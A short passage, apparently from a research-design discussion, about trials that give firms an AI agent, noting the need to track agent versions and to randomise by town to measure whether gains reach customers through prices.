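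Either trial should update the agent as new models come out and record which version each firm used, so that the result applies to the changing service owners buy. Neither trial would measure how much of the gain firms pass on to customers because of competition. To measure that, researchers would have to offer the agent to most firms in some towns and none in others, and compare prices as well as profits.
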